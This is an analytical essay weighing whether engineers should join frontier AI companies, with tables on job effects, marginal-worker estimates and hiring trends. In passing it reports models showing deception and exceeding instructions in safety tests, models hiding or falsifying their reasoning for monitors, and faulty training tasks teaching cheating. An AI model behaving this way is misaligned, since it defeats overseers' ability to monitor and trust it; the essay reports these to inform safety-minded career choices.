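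Speeding up AI progress does harm mainly by leaving other people less time to prepare. Engineers may need years to build chips that can prove what they are computing, and hospitals may need years to stock respirators. If a dangerous model arrives a year sooner, they all have a year less. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), a guide by the charity 80,000 Hours, says that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up progress, either directly or by making the company more successful. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress while nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe.

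Some people doubt that acceleration is always bad, because the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing even if research slows down. If researchers stopped for two years and then started again with several times as many chips, models might improve suddenly, and society would have less time to adapt to each step. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. OpenAI has used a similar argument for developing and releasing AI quickly, though 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, weakened the company's case by pursuing large compute projects. The argument also doesn't justify designing chips or building data centres, since that work adds to the stock of chips that creates the overhang.

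### The case for joining

Supporters point out that much of the protective work has to happen inside the companies. An outsider can't cut OpenAI's test environments off from the internet or decide who may read Anthropic's weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated environments for models in research, close monitoring of models that staff use internally, and safeguards against misuse after release. Engineers build and run all of these. Insiders may also have access to stronger models, more compute and better information than people doing similar work elsewhere.

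A careful company may change how its competitors behave. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's policy influenced theirs. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards for companies. Supporters argue that competitors pay attention only to a company with leading models, so even engineers who don't work on safety contribute by keeping a careful company at the frontier.

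That last argument requires far more trust in the company, because making a company stronger does good only if it uses its strength well, while guarding weights probably does some good even at a careless company. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid general engineering and business jobs unless they strongly trust the company's leaders and structure. The charity discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

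Employees can also object to what their company does. According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities, and OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. But the charity warns in its guide that objections often change nothing or even backfire, and that the hope of influencing a company shouldn't be a big reason to join. Experience inside a company can also be useful to a government later. Jade Leung, whom *What should you do next?* also mentions, once led OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute.

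Staff have the most power when they act together. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and most board members lost their seats. The staff used their power against the board that was supposed to oversee him, so employees' influence doesn't necessarily make a company more cautious.

### The case against joining

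Opponents say that careful employees lend credibility to a reckless project. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of the race to build superintelligence, describes AI company leaders' usual excuse that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't sure whether this is moral, but argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to change the circumstances. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) more kindly calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

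A reputation for safety also helps a company hire people who make its models more capable. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its safety reputation. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic's safety staff may therefore have indirectly helped it recruit someone to build stronger models.

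Pay and contracts can keep employees quiet. OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it or revealing that the agreements existed. It stopped in May 2024 after a public outcry. Companies still pay partly in equity that employees receive only if they stay, so leaving early can be very expensive. Employees who spend every day with colleagues who think the risk is acceptable may also come to agree without having heard a good argument for it.

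*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one more employee wouldn't have much influence. It says that the leading companies spend most of their resources on making AI more capable and have no workable way to align AI smarter than people. If an employee helped find one, a confidentiality agreement might prevent them from sharing it with other companies. This is a serious objection to joining as a safety researcher, but a weaker objection to security work, because an engineer can prevent a theft without solving alignment or publishing anything.

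Well-informed people have drawn opposite conclusions from these arguments. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its models, and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). In August 2026 Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and later announced a move to METR.

### Sorting the jobs

80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at frontier AI companies that directly target catastrophic risk and is wary of most others. This division is too coarse for engineers, because two people with the same job title may do work with opposite effects on risk.

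| Work | Likely effect on risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Lowers it | Keeps dangerous models from people who would remove the safeguards |
| Containing and monitoring AI agents | Probably lowers it | Limits the damage a model can do, whatever its aims |
| Building software for safety tests | Probably lowers it | Helps a company find dangerous behaviour before release |
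| Building products | Probably raises it slightly | Earns money that pays for stronger models |
| Building practice tasks for training | Probably raises it | Improves models directly, though careful work also prevents bad habits |
| Running training clusters and building data centres | Probably raises it | Gives the company more usable compute |
| Making training faster or designing faster chips | Raises it most | Lets the company train stronger models sooner |

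Even the top of the table is open to dispute. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. If training has to wait for security, an engineer who finishes the security work sooner also lets training start sooner. That is still much better than training without the protection, but hardly any job at these companies avoids speeding up AI development.

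Monitoring has a similar drawback, because a company that trusts its monitors may run more agents. Software for safety tests can also be used to train models in the skills being tested. For example, an automatically scored test of whether a model can break into a computer is very close to a practice task that would teach it to do so. An engineer can't control how colleagues reuse the code, but can ask before joining whether the testing and training teams share code.

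Work on how to control models can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, made models easier to control, but it also made them much more useful and so arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this kind of research still lowers risk on balance, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does.

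The charity's view of work done after pretraining now looks out of date. In 2024 it wrote that such work was generally thought less likely to speed up the most powerful AI, because the next generation of models would depend more on scale, data and better algorithms. But in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (November 2026) described reinforcement learning, which usually takes place after pretraining, as one of the techniques behind the rapid gains. An engineer who builds practice tasks for this training may therefore speed up AI more than the 2024 advice suggests. Anthropic found that faulty tasks can also teach a model to cheat, so repairing them belongs higher in the table than building more.

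The choice of company matters most for jobs in the lower half of the table. If one company is much more careful than the others, helping it stay ahead might reduce risk even though dangerous AI would arrive sooner. But its progress could make competitors hurry, and they may copy its methods. An applicant would need good evidence that the company is unusually careful, such as a costly decision it made for safety. Assurances from its staff are weaker evidence, because staff are likely to believe in their company's plans.

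### The evidence from autumn 2026

In September, OpenAI made one such costly decision when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026).

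This is good evidence that test results can stop a release, and so that the people who build the tests can matter. We can learn little from it about whether an engineer on another team could have stopped the release by objecting. OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to sell a model that deceives its users. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision may have delayed the public release by only a few weeks. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from building on the same model internally.

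Recent events had already made OpenAI more cautious. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that new safeguards were guiding the pace of the company's work. It cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. After an incident, an engineer who has a fix ready may have more influence than one who predicted it.

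On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the reason given was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. Their letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

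Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. On either account, employees can lose their jobs over how they work with outside evaluators. The researchers also feared that the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. An engineer whose job involves sharing logs with an auditor should get written rules on what to share.

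The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside. OpenAI had made the promise before the firings, so the announcement doesn't show that the letter changed its plans.

Coxon's situation when he resigned from Anthropic in September was closer to that of an ordinary technical employee. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, quotes Coxon as saying that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, where he had spent three years on pretraining research, was acting responsibly. Coxon gave up equity that would have vested two months later. Antonin reports that the resignation drew more than 115 million views and that lawmakers called for regulation.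 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thought the main difference from earlier resignations was this public support from current staff.

Coxon clearly had an effect on public debate, and having worked at both companies made the warning more credible. But the next engineer to resign would probably have less effect, because most resignations get little attention. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either company slowed down because Coxon left. Earlier, in spring 2024, several senior safety staff left OpenAI, reportedly because their team had not received the 20% of the company's compute that OpenAI had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

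A few days after Coxon resigned, Benton explained his own move in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. Many of his former colleagues feel they can either leave and let less conscientious people take over, or stay and risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton thinks outside checks could change the companies' incentives, and adds that companies could face antitrust claims if they agreed to slow down together. If he is right about competition, an engineer can fix a particular safeguard but can't do much about how fast the company moves overall.

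Mills's report in November suggests that this frustration had spread. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

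The report can't establish what share of staff agree, because its sources are anonymous and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. It does show that both companies can continue to build stronger models while some of their staff are worried. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for monitors, which is a reason to build sandboxes and independent network records rather than monitors that rely on the model's written reasoning.

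On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, addressed employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources, but argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the aim of releasing the next model. He asks safety-minded staff to consider joining groups like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

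Bengio has worked in the field for decades and admits he once played down its dangers because he loved the work. He is also recruiting, and he argues for what staff should do without measuring what they achieve. If one security engineer leaves, the company may just have worse security, but training might slow down if hundreds of skilled people left together, as the threat of a mass departure from OpenAI in 2023 suggests. His advice is therefore much stronger for a group acting together than for someone acting alone, and weaker for people who protect model weights than for people who speed up training.

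### A worked example

Consider an engineer who joins a frontier AI company to protect its weights but whose work also helps training a little. All the inputs here are assumed:

- There is a 2% chance that theft of a dangerous model leads to a catastrophe, and the engineer cuts that chance by one part in 2,000.
- Dangerous capability would otherwise arrive in two years, and the engineer speeds up progress by one part in 6,000.
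- An extra year of preparation would lower the total chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points.

Better protection lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 in a million. Speeding up two years of progress by one part in 6,000 brings the danger forward by about three hours. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so each lost hour raises the chance by about 2.28 in a million, and three hours raise it by 6.8. Overall, the engineer lowers the risk by 3.2 in a million.

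The next table changes one assumption at a time. The figures are chances in a million.

| Assumption | Reduction from security | Increase from acceleration | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 6.8 | 3.2 lower |
| The engineer brings the danger forward by six hours | 10 | 13.7 | 3.7 higher |
| An extra year lowers risk by 4 points | 10 | 13.7 | 3.7 higher |
| The engineer cuts the risk from theft by half as much | 5 | 6.8 | 1.8 higher |
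| Nobody makes use of the extra time | 10 | 0 | 10 lower |
| An extra year raises risk by 1 point, because of an overhang | 10 | −3.4 | 13.4 lower |

With the original values for security and time, the job becomes harmful if the engineer brings the danger forward by more than 4.4 hours. Nobody can estimate that effect to within an hour, or even to within a factor of two. The calculation also leaves out whether someone else would have done the same work.

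An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that joining a company would barely speed up AI. About 6,000 authors had papers at a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field. But one person's contribution to safety is usually tiny too, and in this example the two effects are of similar size. An engineer at a leading company may also speed up progress far more than an average conference author.

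The calculation is more useful for jobs at either end of the sorting. An engineer who protects model weights and speeds up AI development by only half an hour still lowers the risk in all but extreme cases. An engineer who makes a 100-day training run 1% faster saves a day. If that run produces the first dangerous model, and nothing else delays it, the model arrives a day sooner. That raises the chance of catastrophe by 55 in a million, more than five times the assumed benefit of the security work.

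An engineer's duties can also shift from reducing risk to increasing it after they join. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other jobs to people who applied for work on catastrophic risks. Someone hired to protect model weights might agree to help the training team for a month and, on these numbers, do more harm in that month than their security work prevents. The charity advises employees to watch for such changes and to keep enough savings to leave.

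## How much one more worker adds

Someone who takes an important job can make almost no difference if an equally good person would have taken it instead. How much one more worker adds depends on how many people already work on the problem, how much extra effort achieves, and whom the employer would otherwise have hired. Rough counts of the workers exist, but estimates of the other two are mostly guesswork.

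### How many people do this work

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced the security of AI infrastructure with catastrophic risks in mind. Many of them also do other work, so she puts the total effort at 40 to 60 full-time equivalents. Her estimates for individual problems show how unevenly these people are spread. The last two rows are better-staffed fields for comparison.

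| Problem | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights and algorithms from theft | 30–40 |
| Preventing tampering with models during development | 30–50 |
| Verifying what compute is used for | 20–30 |
| Permissions and monitoring for AI systems that work inside a company | 5–15 |
| Controlling who can use dangerous models | 2–10 |
| Preventing and detecting AI systems that run outside their operators' control | 1–5 |
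| Securing AI-generated code | 120–150 |
| Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 |

To get these figures, Chaver listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked on relevant projects. She says she probably missed independent researchers and unpublished work. That could be a large omission, since AI companies keep much of their security work secret. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 engineers to security and related work, which is more people than Chaver counted in the whole field. Many were presumably doing ordinary security work, not designing new defences against states, but ordinary security also protects model weights.

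Counts of people working on chips are even rougher. In mid-2023, 80,000 Hours put compute governance, the use of chips to make AI rules work, at about 10 to 20 full-time equivalents, plus 3 to 12 who used hardware trends to forecast AI progress. The estimate was based on asking some people and tallying known workers, with an allowance for error at the upper end. Chaver's figure of 20 to 30 for verification is newer, but it covers a narrower subject and includes part-time contributors, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how fast the field has grown. One sign of growth is attendance at a meeting on technical AI policy, a niche subject four or five years earlier. Heim guessed in *Day 2 Opening Remarks* that 200 or 300 people had come.

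*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that safety research has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. One reader commented that this was probably a significant underestimate because it left out dozens of organisations. Even by this estimate, infrastructure security has at most a tenth as many people as technical safety research.

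Most of these counts come from organisations that fund or recommend the work. They have no obvious reason to invent numbers, but they most easily notice people in their own networks, and a low count supports their advice.

### Why the fiftieth worker adds less than the fifth

A small field usually has important tasks that nobody is doing. The first people to join can take the best of these, so each additional worker tends to add less than the one before, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. For example, researchers told 80,000 Hours that nobody working on catastrophic risk was an expert on certain aspects of AI hardware. The first such expert could answer questions that have been holding up several projects, while a tenth would mostly check or extend the others' work.

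Some work doesn't follow this pattern. A half-working traffic gateway verifies nothing, so the last engineer needed to finish it may add more than the first. A field may also be small because the problem is too hard or because no company would use the solution. 80,000 Hours says it is unclear whether compute governance needs many more hardware experts or only a few.

A shortage makes each new worker more valuable only if employers can't easily find someone else. If a company has three finalists of similar ability, the one it hires adds little beyond what either of the others would have. If it has searched for a year and found nobody suitable, nearly all the work the new hire does there would otherwise have gone undone.

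How much a hire adds also depends on what the rejected finalists do next. Little is lost if one of them takes another security job that would have stayed empty, but the field loses a worker if they go into advertising instead. Nobody follows up enough rejected candidates to say which is more common.

### One estimate with assumed numbers

Suppose that theft of a dangerous model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, that 50 people work full time on preventing it, and that doubling their number would remove a tenth of the risk. If every further doubling has the same effect, one more person reduces the risk by

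0.01 × 0.1 × log₂(51/50) ≈ 0.000029.

On a logarithmic scale, one extra person is 2.9% of a doubling. That lowers the risk of a catastrophe by about 0.003 percentage points, so this person has about a 29 in a million chance (one in 35,000) of preventing one. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the person saves 29 lives on average. That is a lot for one career, though almost everyone who does this work will never prevent a catastrophe.

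The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Reduction in risk (chances in a million) |
|---|---|
| As above, in a job that would otherwise stay empty | 29 |
| 120 people already work on the problem | 12 |
| Doubling the workforce removes only a hundredth of the risk | 2.9 |
| The risk is 5% | 143 |
| The employer would otherwise hire someone 80% as good | 5.7 |
| There is an even chance that the job stays empty, and otherwise the employer hires someone 80% as good | 17 |
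| The new hire does a third as much as others and takes up a fifth of a colleague's time | 3.8 |

Only the size of the field is based on a count, and that count is rough. The 1% risk is an assumption, and experts disagree about such risks by factors of ten or more. The effect of doubling the workforce is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe how the same decade would have gone with a different number of security engineers. The figures in the table could therefore all be ten times too high or too low, and they exclude any harm from speeding up AI at a frontier company.

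The estimate is more useful for comparing jobs. Replaceability alone changes the result by a factor of five, and an applicant can learn about it by asking how long the job has been open, how many candidates could have done it, and what the team would do if the applicant said no.

This problem is smaller for people who create jobs. If an engineer starts an organisation and hires four people who would not otherwise have entered the field, the field gains five workers. On the original assumptions, that lowers the risk by 137 in a million. Chaver lists founders among the people the field most needs. However, a founder who hires four people away from similar jobs mostly moves existing workers from one organisation to another.

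### What employers say they lack

Chaver says the field most lacks mid-career security engineers who have worked at frontier AI companies, at giant cloud providers or in national security. It also lacks people who know AI hardware and systems in depth, and people who can write standards or persuade companies to adopt them. 80,000 Hours lists similar gaps, and adds the rare people who have both deep security experience and a real understanding of machine learning.

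Job advertisements support part of this. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed the skills that 80,000 Hours attached to jobs on its board between March 2023 and March 2026. Information security was attached to 18.7% of all postings, but to 48.7% of the 645 from AI companies. Among those companies' postings, software engineering was next at 39.2%, followed by research at 37.1%. Anthropic posted 253 of the 645 jobs, but information security was attached to 45.5% of its postings, close to the figure for the whole group.

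80,000 Hours lists only the jobs it thinks could do a lot of good, so this doesn't mean that half the jobs at AI companies are in security. It also made information security a priority path a month after Zurek's data begin. The board therefore partly reflects 80,000 Hours' own view that security work is valuable, and isn't independent evidence for that view. The number of openings at any one time is also modest. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 28 safety, policy and security jobs at OpenAI, 28 at Google DeepMind and seven at RAND.

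However, the employer survey *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reported that leaders of AI safety organisations had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. They did not list security engineers. Many of these organisations may not have been hiring any, but a general shortage should still have shown up in the survey.

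The wider security profession doesn't look short of applicants either. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 American job postings in the first nine months of the year, down 26.4% from 320,210 a year earlier. Leadership jobs fell especially sharply (Coker, 2026, *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*), and compliance jobs made up a growing share of the remaining postings (Zorz, 2026, *The cyber talent shortage?*). In 2023, 80,000 Hours cited an official projection of 35% growth in ten years, which now looks like a poor guide to how easily someone will find a job.

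By contrast, Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* reports that security postings in the G7 countries were 9.5% higher in the six months to March 2026 than in the same months a year earlier. The two sources use different job sites and overlap for only three months, so American demand may have dropped after March, or one of the counts may be wrong. Both count advertisements, and a company can advertise one job several times or fill jobs without advertising them.

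Employers can complain of a shortage and cut staff in the same year. In a survey of 16,029 security workers by ISC2 (2025), a professional association, 36% reported budget cuts and 24% reported layoffs. SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) found that 60% of organisations thought their teams lacked the right skills. SANS sells training and so benefits from that finding, but a lack of the right skills would explain why employers who are cutting staff still complain of a shortage.

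Pay should rise where workers are scarce. Cisco found that American security postings asking for AI skills advertised a median salary 14.9% above that of all security postings. That is a fairly small premium, and part of it may reflect seniority. Most of these jobs involve using AI to protect ordinary companies rather than protecting AI from state attackers. The only pay evidence for the jobs that matter most here is 80,000 Hours' general statement that frontier companies "pay a lot", non-profits can often match other security employers, and governments pay less.

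Employers seem to lack a few kinds of experience more than they lack security workers in general. A hardware security specialist who has defended chips against attacks by states may come close to the first row of the table. A capable generalist is probably nearer the fifth, since companies can now choose from more laid-off security staff.

### How long the work will stay human

AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so engineers there increasingly direct and check work they used to do themselves. If AI can soon do the checking too, the estimate of what one more person adds over a career is far too high.

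The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects this soon. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

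Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. They took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extended several trends, which gave dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date came from a version of their own model restricted to match METR's estimate, and the latest came from a projection of how much help AI companies' staff say they get from AI.

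None of these dates is certain enough to plan a career around. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update in a hurry, warned that it might contain modelling errors, and could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% in that model, even with its most aggressive author's settings.

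Their forecasts have also changed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), barely changed it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their forecasts could be wrong again, in either direction.

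If the November forecast is right, automated AI research will arrive a year or two before the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. The models most worth stealing would then be in buildings that can't keep out a determined state. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal such a model's training recipe and perhaps its weights. A security engineer who shares this forecast should choose work that takes effect within months, such as lowering outbound data limits, over designing a building that opens in 2029. The forecast also makes verification more urgent, because Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause and governments to follow with an international agreement.

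AI will probably take over some parts of these jobs much sooner than others. The division in the table below is a judgement, and AI may progress faster on the work in the middle column than on the work in the last.

| Work | Tasks AI can take over early | Tasks likely to need people for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Writing and reviewing code, sorting alerts | Vetting staff, deciding who gets access |
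| Secure data centres | Checking designs and settings | Building and inspecting shielded rooms, work that needs a clearance |
| Export controls | Searching company records for suspicious buyers | Visiting a site, signing a licence decision, testifying |
| Checking chip use | Writing gateway software, searching it for flaws | Installing equipment, winning the trust of both governments |
| Software repair | Finding flaws, drafting fixes and proofs | Taking responsibility for a release, replacing old devices |
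| Biodefence | Screening DNA orders, analysing sequences | Collecting samples, fitting masks, running trials |

Some of the tasks in the middle column are already being automated. Cisco describes AI agents taking over routine work in security operations centres, where junior analysts used to sort alerts and follow standard checklists.

The last column doesn't mean that as many people will have jobs. A law may require a person to sign every export licence, but if AI does the analysis, one official could sign as many licences as ten officials do now.

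Partial automation can make workers more valuable for a while. In an interview with Qureshi in May 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the example of radiologists. Software reads images well, but reading them takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and employment of radiologists has risen. Cash machines halved the number of staff each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for 20 years, until customers began to bank by phone. Todd expects demand for many jobs to rise and later fall in the same way.

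The earlier formula gives a similar result. If AI makes all 50 workers five times as productive, one more still increases the total effort by 2% and reduces the risk by 29 in a million. But if AI agents instead work without supervision and do as much as 950 people, the next person raises the total from 1,000 to 1,001 and reduces the risk by only 1.4 in a million.

Security in particular may stay in the first of these situations, because a company can't safely let a model it doesn't trust guard itself. Someone has to decide what AI workers may do and notice if they exceed those limits. Chaver counts only 5 to 15 people working on permissions and monitoring for AI workers, and at most five working on AI systems that run outside their operators' control. These two fields become more important as AI takes over more of a company's work. Growing a field from three people to four is 42% of a doubling,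 compared with 2.9% for growing it from 50 to 51, so a newcomer who can make progress in one of these fields may add far more than in a larger one.

### Beginners and people changing careers

Beginners have the hardest time finding jobs. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at 69 jobs open in June at eight AI safety organisations. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. About half of the 11 jobs that stated a minimum asked for at least four years' experience. The sample is small, but Anthropic's job listings had a similar share of early-career openings. Junior openings are also rare in the wider security market. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports that only 0.7% of G7 security postings had junior titles, and that postings with senior titles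 grew by 65% while junior ones grew by 5.9%.

AI may be making this worse by taking over the tasks that beginners used to learn from. Small organisations also have few senior people to supervise them, so a beginner may end up in the last row of the earlier table, doing a third as much work as others and using a fifth of a colleague's time. Beginners become more productive as they learn, but the field may no longer need them by then. 80,000 Hours advises them to become expert quickly in one narrow subject, such as a single method of hardware verification. An ordinary job in cloud or hardware security is a reasonable alternative, because a large team can spare the time to train people and the skills are useful even if AI progress slows.

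Experienced people have better odds. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) notes that employers often want people with decades of experience but don't advertise for them, so it makes sense for a senior engineer to write to organisations directly. Barnes reports that for jobs outside technical AI research, one to three years of relevant experience and a short course or fellowship on AI can be enough. That is less experience than the four-year minimum in the job listings, and applicants can easily test Barnes's claim by applying.

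Changing careers into security is common. In a survey by the professional association ISACA (2025), 46% of respondents said more than half of their security staff had come from other fields. But the share of organisations that train people for such a move fell from 41% to 29% in a year, so career changers increasingly have to train themselves. The easiest moves are probably those that use most of a person's existing expertise, such as a data centre engineer learning to inspect AI clusters or a payment-terminal tester learning to attack the casing around an AI chip.

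How long to spend training depends on how long the work will last. Suppose, with invented odds, that a job has an even chance of becoming obsolete because of AI at the end of 2027, and otherwise lasts until the end of 2036. Someone who starts work in January 2027 would average 5.5 years of useful work, while someone who first takes a two-year course would average four. The course is worth taking only if it makes each year of work at least 38% more useful. For a three-month course, the figure is only 5%.
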